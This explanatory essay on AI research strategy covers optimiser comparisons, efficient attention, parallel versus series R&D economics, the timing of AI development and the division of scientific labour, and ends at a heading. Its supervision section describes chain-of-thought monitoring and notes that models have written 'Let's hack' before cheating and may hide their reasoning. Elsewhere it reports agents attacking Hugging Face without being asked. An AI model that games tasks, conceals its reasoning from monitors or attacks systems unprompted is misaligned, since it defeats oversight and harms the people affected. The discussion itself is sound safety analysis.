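An *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training text. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, and many papers have reported optimisers that train models twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten rivals against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

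They tuned every optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. Differences in tuning alone explained many of the published claims. On a small model, correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW twice as fast. A new optimiser that was twice as fast as the old recipe might therefore have been no better than AdamW with the right learning rate.

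The best alternative optimisers trained 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. One of them was Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of weights together, while AdamW treats each weight separately. Extrapolating the trend to 7 billion parameters suggested that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW. Optimisers also changed rank late in training, so stopping a comparison early could give the wrong winner.

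Later experiments make it much less clear that Muon's advantage disappears as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used a different rule to adjust the learning rate and a related setting as the models grew, and Muon's advantage stayed at about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a sequel to the original study, changed how Muon controls the size of the weights. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

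Meanwhile, large laboratories had started using Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the two optimisers in training a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion words or word fragments. It reports that Muon performed clearly better once the engineers increased the batch size gradually at the start of training.

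The extrapolation to 7 billion parameters was careful, but it applied to one version of Muon, set up in one way. Dropping Muon because of it would have been a mistake, at least judged by pre-training loss.

Results differ on other measures. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps in image-type models of up to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, so AdamW had the lower loss at equal training time for much of the run. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Muon did better with little pre-training data, but AdamW overtook it with enough data, and larger models reached that point with less data per parameter. If this holds at the largest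 sizes, the laboratories that switched to Muon may have gained less than their pre-training curves suggested.

### Cheaper attention in industry

Full attention, the kind in the original transformer, takes a lot of compute on long texts. Alternatives include linear attention, which compresses earlier words into a fixed-size summary, sliding-window attention, which uses only nearby words, and sparse attention, which uses only a selection of earlier words. Companies that serve long documents or long-running agents could save a lot of money with any of these.

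The Chinese company MiniMax made the biggest public commitment to linear attention. Its MiniMax-01 model used a form called Lightning Attention to limit the growth in computation as texts get longer (LMSYS, 2025). M2, the 230-billion-parameter model the company released in October 2025, went back to full attention in every layer.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, wrote *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* after receiving many questions about the choice. He said the team was still working on more efficient attention. MiniMax's published version (2025) adds that in real products efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it clearly beats full attention.

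The weakness had been hard to see in ordinary tests. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the linear and sliding-window versions developed serious problems at larger scale with multi-hop reasoning (connecting clues from different parts of a long text). Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that MiniMax went against the trend, since many recent models mix full attention with a mechanism that needs less compute.

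Other Chinese laboratories continued to combine linear and full attention. In the month MiniMax gave up linear attention, Moonshot AI's Kimi team released Kimi Linear, which uses it in most layers and full attention in the rest. Alibaba's Qwen team had used a similar design in Qwen3-Next a month earlier and kept it in Qwen3.5 in 2026. Both teams used newer kinds of linear attention than MiniMax, and different training data, so outsiders can't tell whether MiniMax had found a general limit or a fault in its own version.

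Many people online concluded from M2 that efficient attention was dead. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) replied that MiniMax had not claimed this. He had an interest in the answer because his own team was betting on mixed designs, but events soon supported him. On 26 May 2026 MiniMax's head of research and development posted a diagram of a new sparse attention method, which most readers took as a preview of the next model, M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's figures, which cover only speed: with a million words or word fragments, the model reads its input 9.7 times faster and writes its answer 15.6 times faster.

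MiniMax had tested two kinds of efficient attention at scale and rejected both, but seven months later it was promoting another. Its decision on M2 still looks reasonable, because a company with a product to ship needs the method that works this year. A researcher choosing a topic for the next three years would have been wrong to conclude from it that efficient attention in general would not work.

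### When to continue and when to stop

A new method usually competes against one that thousands of people have spent years improving. In the learning-rate example, tuning just one setting doubled AdamW's speed, which is as large a gain as most inventors claim for a new optimiser. So if a new method does worse in its first comparison, that is only weak evidence against it.

Suppose one new method in ten is better than the existing method at large scale. If good methods lose their first untuned trial 80% of the time and bad ones 95% of the time, a loss lowers the chance that a new method is good only from 10% to about 9%. Suppose the team then tunes both the new and existing methods equally and tests them at several sizes, and the gap narrows as size increases for 70% of the good methods that lost the first trial and 15% of the bad ones. If the gap narrows, the chance that the new method is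 good rises to about 30%. If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but the second experiment would be far more useful than the first under most plausible ones.

To test a new method against an established one properly, a team should train the established method several times to measure the noise, tune both methods with equal effort, and compare them only at the end of training. It should use at least three sizes, with the largest using about a hundred times the computation of the smallest, and write down where it expects the curves to cross before running the largest.

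| Result after equal tuning | Decision |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks by more than the noise at each size, and the predicted crossing is at an affordable size | Continue, but pay only for the next size up |
| The gap stays the same or grows | Stop, unless the method saves time or memory that people need |
| The new method is ahead at every size | Continue, and test it on real tasks as well as loss |
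| Training breaks down at a larger size | Allow one repair with a fixed budget, then stop |
| The new method misses its predicted crossing twice | Stop |

In the invented example at the start, method B needs 6.7 times as much computation as A at the first size, 2.7 times at the second and 1.07 times at the third. This shrinking gap is a good reason to continue with B, although it has lost every comparison so far. If B had needed about 6.7 times as much at all three sizes, its supporters would have no evidence that a bigger run would help. The last row of the table matters because some supporters will always say that the crossing is just beyond the largest model anyone has trained, and no result could prove them wrong if they can keep moving it.

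Today's chips suit the transformer, so a team comparing methods should record both the number of operations and the time they take. If a method uses fewer operations but takes longer, it may only need better software, which is an easier problem to fix than a poor scaling exponent.

These rules work for comparing two ways of doing the same task, such as predicting the next word, but much less well for choosing between routes to general intelligence. LeCun's world models make predictions within their own abstract summaries of a scene, so their loss isn't comparable to a language model's. Researchers would have to compare the routes on tests of general ability, where small systems often score close to zero. Language models did so for years on Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and no curve fitted to those early scores would have predicted how well reasoning models did.

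## When does it pay to pursue several routes at once?

Experts cannot reliably rank research directions in advance, and small trials reveal little about how whole routes compare. A laboratory or funder can therefore back several routes at once, which economists call a *parallel strategy*. Under a *series strategy*, it tries one route and moves to the next only if the first fails. Working in parallel means spending money on routes that will lose. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, began working out when that spending is worthwhile.

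### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson published the standard example in 1961, and Scherer restates and corrects it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs on paper. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design can also be made to work, but it needs $100 million and 50 months.

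With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With $n$ prototypes at once, the Air Force is stuck with a poor design only if all of them are poor, which has a probability of $0.6^n$. So

$$\text{cost} = 10n + 50 + 50 \times 0.6^n \qquad \text{months} = 40 + 30 \times 0.6^n$$

A second prototype costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. Two paths are therefore cheaper and faster than one. A third prototype saves only $7.2 million, so the Air Force should stop at two if it considers only money. But the third also saves 4.3 months, and Nelson supposed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved. At that price, a third prototype is worth building but a fourth isn't.

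Scherer objected that Nelson had compared only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could instead build one prototype, build a second if the first is poor, and, if the second is also poor, build a third and develop it whatever its test shows. This three-stage series strategy costs less than any of the parallel strategies but takes much longer. The last row of the table applies Nelson's figures to a mixed plan, which builds two prototypes at once and, if both are poor, builds two more.

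| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost plus $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four in parallel | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Three in series | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two, then two more if needed | 83.7 | 51.1 | 134.8 |

The mixed plan is nearly as fast as building two prototypes in parallel and $4.3 million cheaper, because the second pair is usually not built.

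Scherer found the same pattern in larger calculations. In one, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the experiments have to run in the first year, the most profitable plan is 108 experiments, with a 66% chance that at least one works. Spreading them over two years raises the profit substantially. The best plan then allows for up to 174 experiments and an 83% chance of success, although an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. Third and fourth years add little. An earlier calculation of his suggests starting small. Each project has a 5% chance of success, and there are six periods in which to reach a 95% chance that at least one works. The cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 projects.

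The best number of paths to pursue at once rises with the benefits of success and, in general, as each attempt becomes less likely to succeed. People who want many routes to general intelligence can cite both results, since the prize could be enormous and nobody has good odds. But long odds favour more paths only if success is worth enough to cover their cost. With a 1% chance of success per experiment, Scherer found no profitable plan when success was worth less than about $10,000 a year.

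So far, this section has treated all successes as equally valuable. When they differ in value, the case for parallel work is stronger, because a later success may be better than the first. Scherer simulated this as throwing darts blindly at boards that each held 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few huge. A second hit on the same payoff earned nothing. When throws cost $4,000 or less, the best plan was to make at least 100. His results for expensive throws are much less reliable. At $8,000 a throw, he still found a healthy average profit from 20 throws, but the average payoff on the boards was only $7,032, so the profit must have been luck.

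### Five ways to make bomb material

The atomic bomb is probably the most famous project to pursue several routes at once. In May 1942 US officials had five methods of producing fissile material and expected each to cost about $100 million. Scherer recounts that they supported all five at first and carried four into production. They also kept two bomb designs until the end of the war. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another, and the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to compress a ball of plutonium.

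Trying one method at a time could easily have meant starting with the wrong one. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, which both separate the useful form of uranium from the rest. The centrifuge proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion worked, but the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from using it together with electromagnetic separation, a competing method. Nobody had counted the chance to combine them among the benefits of funding both.

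A 1960 book by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean claims that the successful method at first looked like one of the least promising. Scherer points out that they name neither the method nor the date, and that the perceived ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Scherer's claim is weaker than the book's, but it is still a good argument for parallel work, because a ranking that keeps changing is a poor guide to which methods to drop.

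A funder in 1942 was right to drop the centrifuge but would have been wrong to conclude that it would never work, since it later became poorer countries' preferred method of enriching uranium.

The bomb project resembled Nelson's aircraft in the ways that favour parallel work, since every month mattered in wartime and one success was enough. It resembles the search for general intelligence much less, because officials knew they needed a certain quantity of a certain material and could measure how much each plant produced. Researchers have no equivalent measure for comparing the output of a world-model laboratory with that of a language model. All five methods also depended on the assumption that enough of the material would sustain an explosive chain reaction. If that had been false, officials would have lost their whole investment.

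### Routes that fail together

Five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, give a 67% chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$$

Now suppose that all five rely on the same doubtful assumption. There is a 50% chance that it is false, in which case they all fail. If it is true, each has a 40% chance. Any single route still has a 20% chance, just as before, but the chance of at least one success is only

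$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^5) = 0.46$$

Economists call this *correlated failure*. Because of it, adding more routes of the same kind cannot raise the chance of success above 50%.

| Routes supported | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Five independent, 20% each | 67% |
| Five that share the assumption | 46% |
| Ten that share it | 50% |
| Four that share it and one independent at 20% | 55% |
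| Three that share it and two independent at 20% | 61% |
| Five that share it and one independent at 10% | 52% |

Adding one outsider with a 10% chance helps more than adding five more insiders with a 20% chance each. An outsider with a 3% chance would help about as much as a sixth insider. Someone who compares proposals one at a time will miss this, because 20% looks better than 3%.

Funders mostly assess proposals one at a time. In *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, Buzzacchi (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which reviewers score each proposal and the agency funds the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. This procedure takes no account of how the projects' risks combine, but Buzzacchi warns against expecting too much from correcting it. A public agency need not avoid risk as a pensioner would, and one agency among many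 can specialise if the others fund what it leaves out. Diversifying also would not automatically lead an agency to choose bolder projects.

Most routes to general intelligence share assumptions. Language models, JEPA-style world models and most agents that learn from experience all use large neural networks, trained on specialized chips through small adjustments to their weights. A funder who supports all three is hedged if text prediction fails, but not if that kind of learning has a basic limit. Neuromorphic chips and program search would be better hedges, even for a funder who thinks neither is promising. When choosing hedges, a list of what would have to be true for each route to work is more useful than the routes' labels.

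The percentages in the table are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. For any plausible figures, though, the gain from adding another route depends on how likely it is to fail if the routes already supported fail.

Correlation also strengthens the case for a series strategy. If one of the five related routes fails, that is evidence against the shared assumption, and each remaining route's chance of success drops from 20% to 15%. It falls to about 11% after two failures and about 7% after three. Someone trying the routes in turn could then switch to a different family, while someone who had started all five together would already have spent resources on each of them.

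### Which route to try first

A laboratory that can fund only one big trial at a time must decide what order to run them in. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for a simplified problem. Each option is a closed box. Opening it costs $c$ and reveals a reward $x$, whose probability distribution is known in advance. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

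Weitzman gives every box a *reservation price* $z$. This is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If time and interest don't matter, $z$ is the solution to

$$c = E[\max(x - z,\ 0)]$$

where $E$ means the expected value. The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best reward in hand is higher than the reservation price of every box still closed.

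His example has two technologies that would make the same product more cheaply. Only one would be used. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. On its own, alpha is worth 77.5 − 15 = 62.5 on average, and omega only 48 − 20 = 28. Alpha is also cheaper and much less risky, so most people would develop it first.

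Alpha's reservation price solves 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), which gives 70. Omega's solves 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), which gives 140, so omega should come first. Starting with omega is worth 78, and starting with alpha is worth 75. The searcher pays for omega in either order, because omega is worth trying even after alpha has succeeded. If omega comes first and works, which happens a fifth of the time, the searcher saves the 15 that alpha would have cost. The expected saving is a fifth of 15, or 3, which is the whole difference.

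Weitzman included interest of 10% per period and gave omega a longer development time, which narrows the gap between the two orders to 56.3 against 55.9 but doesn't change which is better. When to try a risky option depends only on its chance of a result good enough to end the search. Its worst outcomes don't matter, because a searcher who finds nothing can go back to the safer option.

When every success would be worth the same amount $R$, and a box contains either $R$ or nothing, the formula reduces to

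$$z = R - \frac{c}{p}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. The searcher should then try the option with the most probability per dollar. If success is worth enough to justify both, a $10 million project with a 5% chance should come before a $100 million project with a 30% chance, because the first costs $200 million per success on average and the second $333 million.

Weitzman acknowledges that his rule does not allow for related options, work on several options at once, dropping a project halfway, or options that turn up later. These omissions seriously limit its use for AI research. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) addresses the first by keeping the rule but recalculating the reservation prices after each box is opened. One version uses the exact result, and the other uses only the fact that it wasn't good enough to stop. Failed AI projects usually provide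 only the second kind of information, because outsiders hear that something did not work but seldom learn why.

The rule is still useful because laboratories tend to start with the most promising route and leave the long shots for later. A long shot should come early if it takes few resources to test and could make the main project unnecessary.

### When concentrating is better

In all the examples so far, each route had a fixed cost, but a laboratory can choose how much to spend on a route. If halving a route's budget cuts its chance of success by much more than half, there are *increasing returns* to concentration, and splitting the budget can be a mistake.

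Suppose a laboratory could spend its whole budget on one route for a 40% chance of success, or divide it equally among four independent routes. If each of the four would then have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19%, so the laboratory should concentrate on one route. If each would have a 15% chance, the combined chance is 48%, and it should divide the money. The break-even point is about 12% per route, or higher if the routes share assumptions.

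AI has many sources of increasing returns. A training run that is too small may not show the ability researchers care about. Engineers get better at a method by using it, and chipmakers and software developers serve whichever method has the most users. A similar concern arises in venture capital. Buzzacchi notes that researchers studying venture capital funds consider the expertise managers lose when they spread investments too widely.

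Within an established route, though, the returns to computation diminish. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan's team measured for language models, training with 10% less computation raises the loss by only about 0.5%, and training with half as much raises it by 3.5%. So a large laboratory could move a tenth of its computing to other routes and barely harm its main model. It might still refuse because customers can switch to a rival whose model is slightly better, but competition does not make the last tenth of its computing any more productive.

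The first few million dollars spent on a new route may have increasing returns, while the last few billion spent on the leading one almost certainly have diminishing returns. A laboratory should therefore give two or three alternatives enough people and computing to get a clear result, rather than spend the same money on ten alternatives with two people each.

### When the trial is the expensive part

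Nelson's argument depends on cheap prototypes. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an early version of the argument, recommends parallel work most clearly when the advance sought is large, when it is very uncertain which approach is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. In the aircraft example, raising the price of a prototype from $10 million to $20 million changes the answer. A second prototype saves at most $19.2 million, even with each month valued at $1 million, so the Air Force should build only one.

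Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, argues that starting several projects and dropping most of them is worthwhile when early, inexpensive stages narrow the uncertainty. DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five into further experiments. But if a system costs $100 million to develop and nobody can improve the first estimates without spending the whole amount, running several projects teaches nothing in time to be useful. The decision maker should then choose the project that looks best on the initial estimates, though Klein allows that one could still pay for a second as insurance.

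Testing whether language models improve with scale is cheaper than it looks, because developers can measure the loss of small models and extrapolate to larger ones. New routes are harder to test, because early scores near zero, like those of language models on Chollet's puzzles, give developers nothing to extrapolate from. If a new kind of system shows no progress until someone has spent a billion dollars on it, only a few organisations can afford to test even one.

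Klein's evidence suggests that a trial seldom settles whether a design is good. He and his colleagues made about fifty case studies of military projects. In ten of a dozen radar programmes, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Of 24 weapon systems, only three ended up with the engine planners first chose. Nelson's assumption that a $10 million prototype can neatly sort good designs from poor ones is therefore generous.

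The engines also suggest a cheaper form of parallel work, in which a project commits to one overall design but keeps several options open for the parts most likely to fail. A laboratory that can't afford two routes may be able to afford two memory systems or two training methods within one route. This protects it if a part fails, but not if the route itself is wrong.

### Learning between projects, and routes nobody has thought of

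Lessons from one project can help another, and Scherer found that how this affects strategy depends on when the lessons arrive. If people learn mainly from finished projects, they should run more projects one after another, so that each attempt can use what the last one revealed. If teams can help one another while they work, running projects in parallel becomes more worthwhile. OpenAI's Dota project tested the algorithm that later helped train ChatGPT, but the learning carried over only because the same company ran both projects and its staff could see the code. Rival companies that keep their methods secret pay for parallel work and get much less of this benefit.

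A harder problem is that every formula in this section needs a probability of success. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from *Knightian uncertainty*, where they aren't. Buzzacchi sets the second kind aside to do the mathematics, which is reasonable for a paper about ordinary grants. For general intelligence, Knightian uncertainty may be most of the problem. Someone listing the options for language processing in 2012 could not have assigned a probability to the transformer, because it had not been invented.

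One can also reverse the calculation to find the lowest chance of success that would justify testing a route. If the test costs $20 million and success would be worth $10 billion, the test is worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%. This break-even chance can rule out a bad gamble when the prize is modest. But the prize for general intelligence is so large that almost every proposal would pass, including some very implausible ones, so the break-even chance doesn't help in choosing among a hundred routes to it.

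It is more practical to treat the search for new routes as an option of its own and fund people with no fixed plan. A funder can't estimate the chance that an idea nobody has had will succeed, but could look at how often small exploratory grants have produced a direction that others took up. That has happened more than once, so the funder could make an estimate from it, though a rough one, because old successes may be a poor guide to new ones.

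### Is sooner better?

Nelson counted each month of delay as a loss of $1 million. Scherer improved on this by pointing out that delay postpones the benefits of using the invention, so the loss depends on those benefits. Both assumed that people would want the invention as soon as they could get it. Many people who work on AI no longer assume this about general intelligence.

Suppose instead that every extra month is *worth* $1 million. One path then has a net cost of 90 − 58 = $32 million, two in parallel cost $37.2 million, and three cost $44.3 million. The three-stage series strategy costs only $14.7 million, so the ranking of the parallel strategies has reversed and the slowest plan wins. Among the series strategy and the purely parallel ones, the best choice changes with the value of time as follows:

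| Value of finishing a month sooner | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Negative, zero or up to $0.51 million | Three in series |
| $0.51–0.65 million | Two in parallel |
| $0.65–2.2 million | Three in parallel |
| $2.2–4.8 million | Four in parallel |

People who want slower progress mostly mean that a limited delay would be valuable if researchers used it well. They don't usually mean that every month of delay brings the same fixed reward, which would imply that nobody should ever start.

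In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thinks that "an extra year or two" spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needs pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

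*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legal speed limits but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Critics thought this was far too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group wants companies to pause AI research while governments negotiate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) attacks Anthropic's first voluntary step, which is to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

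The value of a month's delay depends on what safety researchers can do with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and also finish within 30 months. In his scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model 57-fold. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17 months, even with all the laboratory's computing. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. The scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured the real productivity, so the model shows what the value of delay depends on but not how large it is.

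Delay also does harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies $(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$, which means $x$ is below about 97%. When he assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often better, but usually for less than ten years. If safety improves very slowly, he finds that launching earlier is better in most cases, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly.

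The 97% figure depends heavily on whose interests are counted. Someone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be right on that view. Other dangers matter too. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks that superintelligence might help remove. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar argument about economic growth. A society that grows faster may face more danger each year but spend fewer years in danger, because it can pay for safety sooner.

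People who want to delay a technology's use can still support fast research, if the finished system can be held back. In the aircraft example, the mixed plan costs $3.3 million more than the three-stage series and finishes 14.6 months sooner. The Air Force could finish the aircraft early and leave it in its hangar until it had trained the pilots. Bostrom recommends something similar for many of his cases, with fast development followed by a short pause before full deployment. An AI system is harder to hold back, because thieves can copy it, rivals learn that it is possible, and its owner may need the revenue. If nobody can enforce the pause, slowing research may be the only way to delay deployment.

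### Routes that are harder to supervise

The choice of route also affects how well people can supervise the result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that today's reasoning models happen to be easier to supervise. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down, so on a long problem it must use its written reasoning, called a chain of thought, as working memory. People or other programs can read that text for signs of misbehaviour, such as "Let's hack", which models have written before cheating on a task.

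Researchers are also developing architectures that reason in *latent space*, using lists of numbers that are never turned into words. Such models might be more capable, but they would leave little or no text to read. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with a new architecture of this kind, and explain the decision publicly if they release the model. They concede that readable reasoning is an imperfect safeguard, since a model may hide its reasons or do harm without long reasoning. Sutskever, whose company is looking for a new way for machines to learn, endorsed the paper. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring how easily a reader can follow the reasoning and how much of it appears in the text, which would let a laboratory compare architectures' scores before choosing one.

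Weitzman's formula can also account for danger. In a footnote he suggests treating the discount on a box as the chance that opening it causes a catastrophe, which destroys all the rewards and ends the search. In the example without interest, omega should then come before the safer alpha only if its chance of catastrophe is below about 13%. Even that threshold is generous, because the formula counts a catastrophe as earning nothing rather than as a loss.

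A new route may also make existing safety research less useful. In Gan's model, what researchers learn about today's systems protects people from later, stronger ones. If that knowledge loses its value, it becomes harder to keep both the ceiling and the deadline. Amodei's extra year or two would go to studying language models, and if the field then moved to a very different kind of system, researchers would have to redo some of that work. This is a reason to stay with a familiar route, but it would also justify staying with one that can never be made safe.

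Pursuing several routes at once can help with supervision if one organisation controls which system is used. Suppose each of five independent routes has a 40% chance of working, and half of the ones that work are easy to supervise. One route then has a 20% chance of producing a working system that is easy to supervise. With all five, the chance of getting at least one such system is 67%, and the organisation can use it and shelve the others. The chance that at least one route produces a working system that is *hard* to supervise is also 67%, and if five competing companies own the routes, nobody is in a position to shelve that system.

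## Will researchers spread out on their own?

The calculations about parallel work assumed that somebody decides how many routes to support. In most of science, though, researchers pick their own topics, each hoping to back the approach that works. Since the late 1980s, philosophers and economists have modelled whether these choices produce a sensible division of labour, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

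### Kitcher's problem

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have revealed the structure, so they never find it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few of them had built models.

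How many depends on how quickly each method responds to extra people. In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds when $n$ people use it is

$$p(n) = p\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p$ is the chance that it would work given unlimited effort, and $k$ is its responsiveness. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both work.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, X-rays have a 60% chance of working, models have a 30% chance, and $k$ is 0.2 for both. (These numbers are invented.)

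| Chemists on X-rays | Chemists on models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59% |
| 15 | 5 | 76% |
| 12 | 8 | 79% |

The twentieth chemist on X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance of success, while the first one on models adds 5.4. Kitcher's formula for the best number of chemists to put on the favourite method is $(kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2)/2k$, where $N$ is the size of the group, and here it gives 11.7. The formula also implies that a group of only three should all use X-rays, because even the third chemist adds more there than she would alone with the models.

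Kitcher accepts that scientists may believe in one theory and work on another, but doubts that this solves the problem. Someone who wants to find the truth *herself* should work on whatever is most likely to be true. She has a reason to work on the second-best idea only if she cares whether the community finds the truth and accepts that she will probably fail. A few scientists have worked on the theory that seemed less likely, whatever their motives. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

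### Competing for the prize

Kitcher's second group of chemists is much less noble. They want a famous prize, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance is therefore her method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has about a 3% chance. The first to switch to models would have a 5.4% chance, so she switches, and others follow.

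In the example, the switching stops when 15 people are working on X-rays and five on models. Each chemist then has a 3.8% chance, and nobody can gain by moving. By switching out of self-interest, the chemists have raised the group's chance of success from 59% to 76%.

Michael Strevens extended this argument in 2003. Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this rule makes sense because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. The rule also gives scientists a reason to consider how many others are already working on an approach, as well as how good it is, so some move to less crowded ones.

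The mechanism can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's other version of the model, the returns to adding people grow slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Suppose six chemists are enough to get everything out of either method. Dividing the 20 into 14 and six would then give a 90% chance of success, against 60% with everyone on X-rays. But a chemist who switched to the toy models alone would have only a 2.2% chance of the prize, compared with 3% if she stayed on X-rays, so nobody switches. Two who switched together would each have a 3.9% chance, and others would then have reason to follow them.

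Kitcher concludes that a field can benefit from laboratory heads who can move several people to another approach at once. The more people an approach needs before it produces results, the larger the group that has to move together. This matters for any route to general intelligence that produces no results until a whole team has built a sizeable system.

The prize model also assumes that scientists roughly know each method's chances and how many people are using it. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave. People in AI often know which topics are crowded at universities, but know much less about companies' private work.

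### Why rivals choose similar projects

Three years before Kitcher's paper, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) studied the same kind of reward in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. They compared the projects that two competing laboratories choose with the pair that would be best for society, assuming that society benefits only from the better result and that the winner takes the whole reward. Under fairly general conditions, the laboratories choose projects that are too similar.

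A simplified example shows why. Two laboratories compete for a $100 million prize, which they split if both succeed. The usual project has a 40% chance of success, and if both laboratories choose it, they succeed or fail together. One of them could switch to an unusual project, which has a 20% chance of success whether or not the usual one succeeds.

| | Both choose the usual project | One switches |
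|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 40% | 52% |
| Switching laboratory's expected prize | $20 million | $16 million |
| Other laboratory's expected prize | $20 million | $36 million |

If one laboratory switches to the unusual project, the chance of a discovery rises by 12 percentage points, but that laboratory loses $4 million on average and its rival gains $16 million. The rival gains because it no longer has to share the prize every time it succeeds. A laboratory that cares only about its own winnings therefore stays where it is. It would switch only if the unusual project had more than a 25% chance of success, although society would gain at any chance above zero.

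Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competition can make projects too risky. A laboratory that earns nothing for coming a close second has a reason to prefer projects that could turn out either very well or very badly. So rivals may choose similar projects and still take large risks. The companies that spend billions of dollars on similar training runs fit this description fairly well.

### Do the philosophers and economists disagree?

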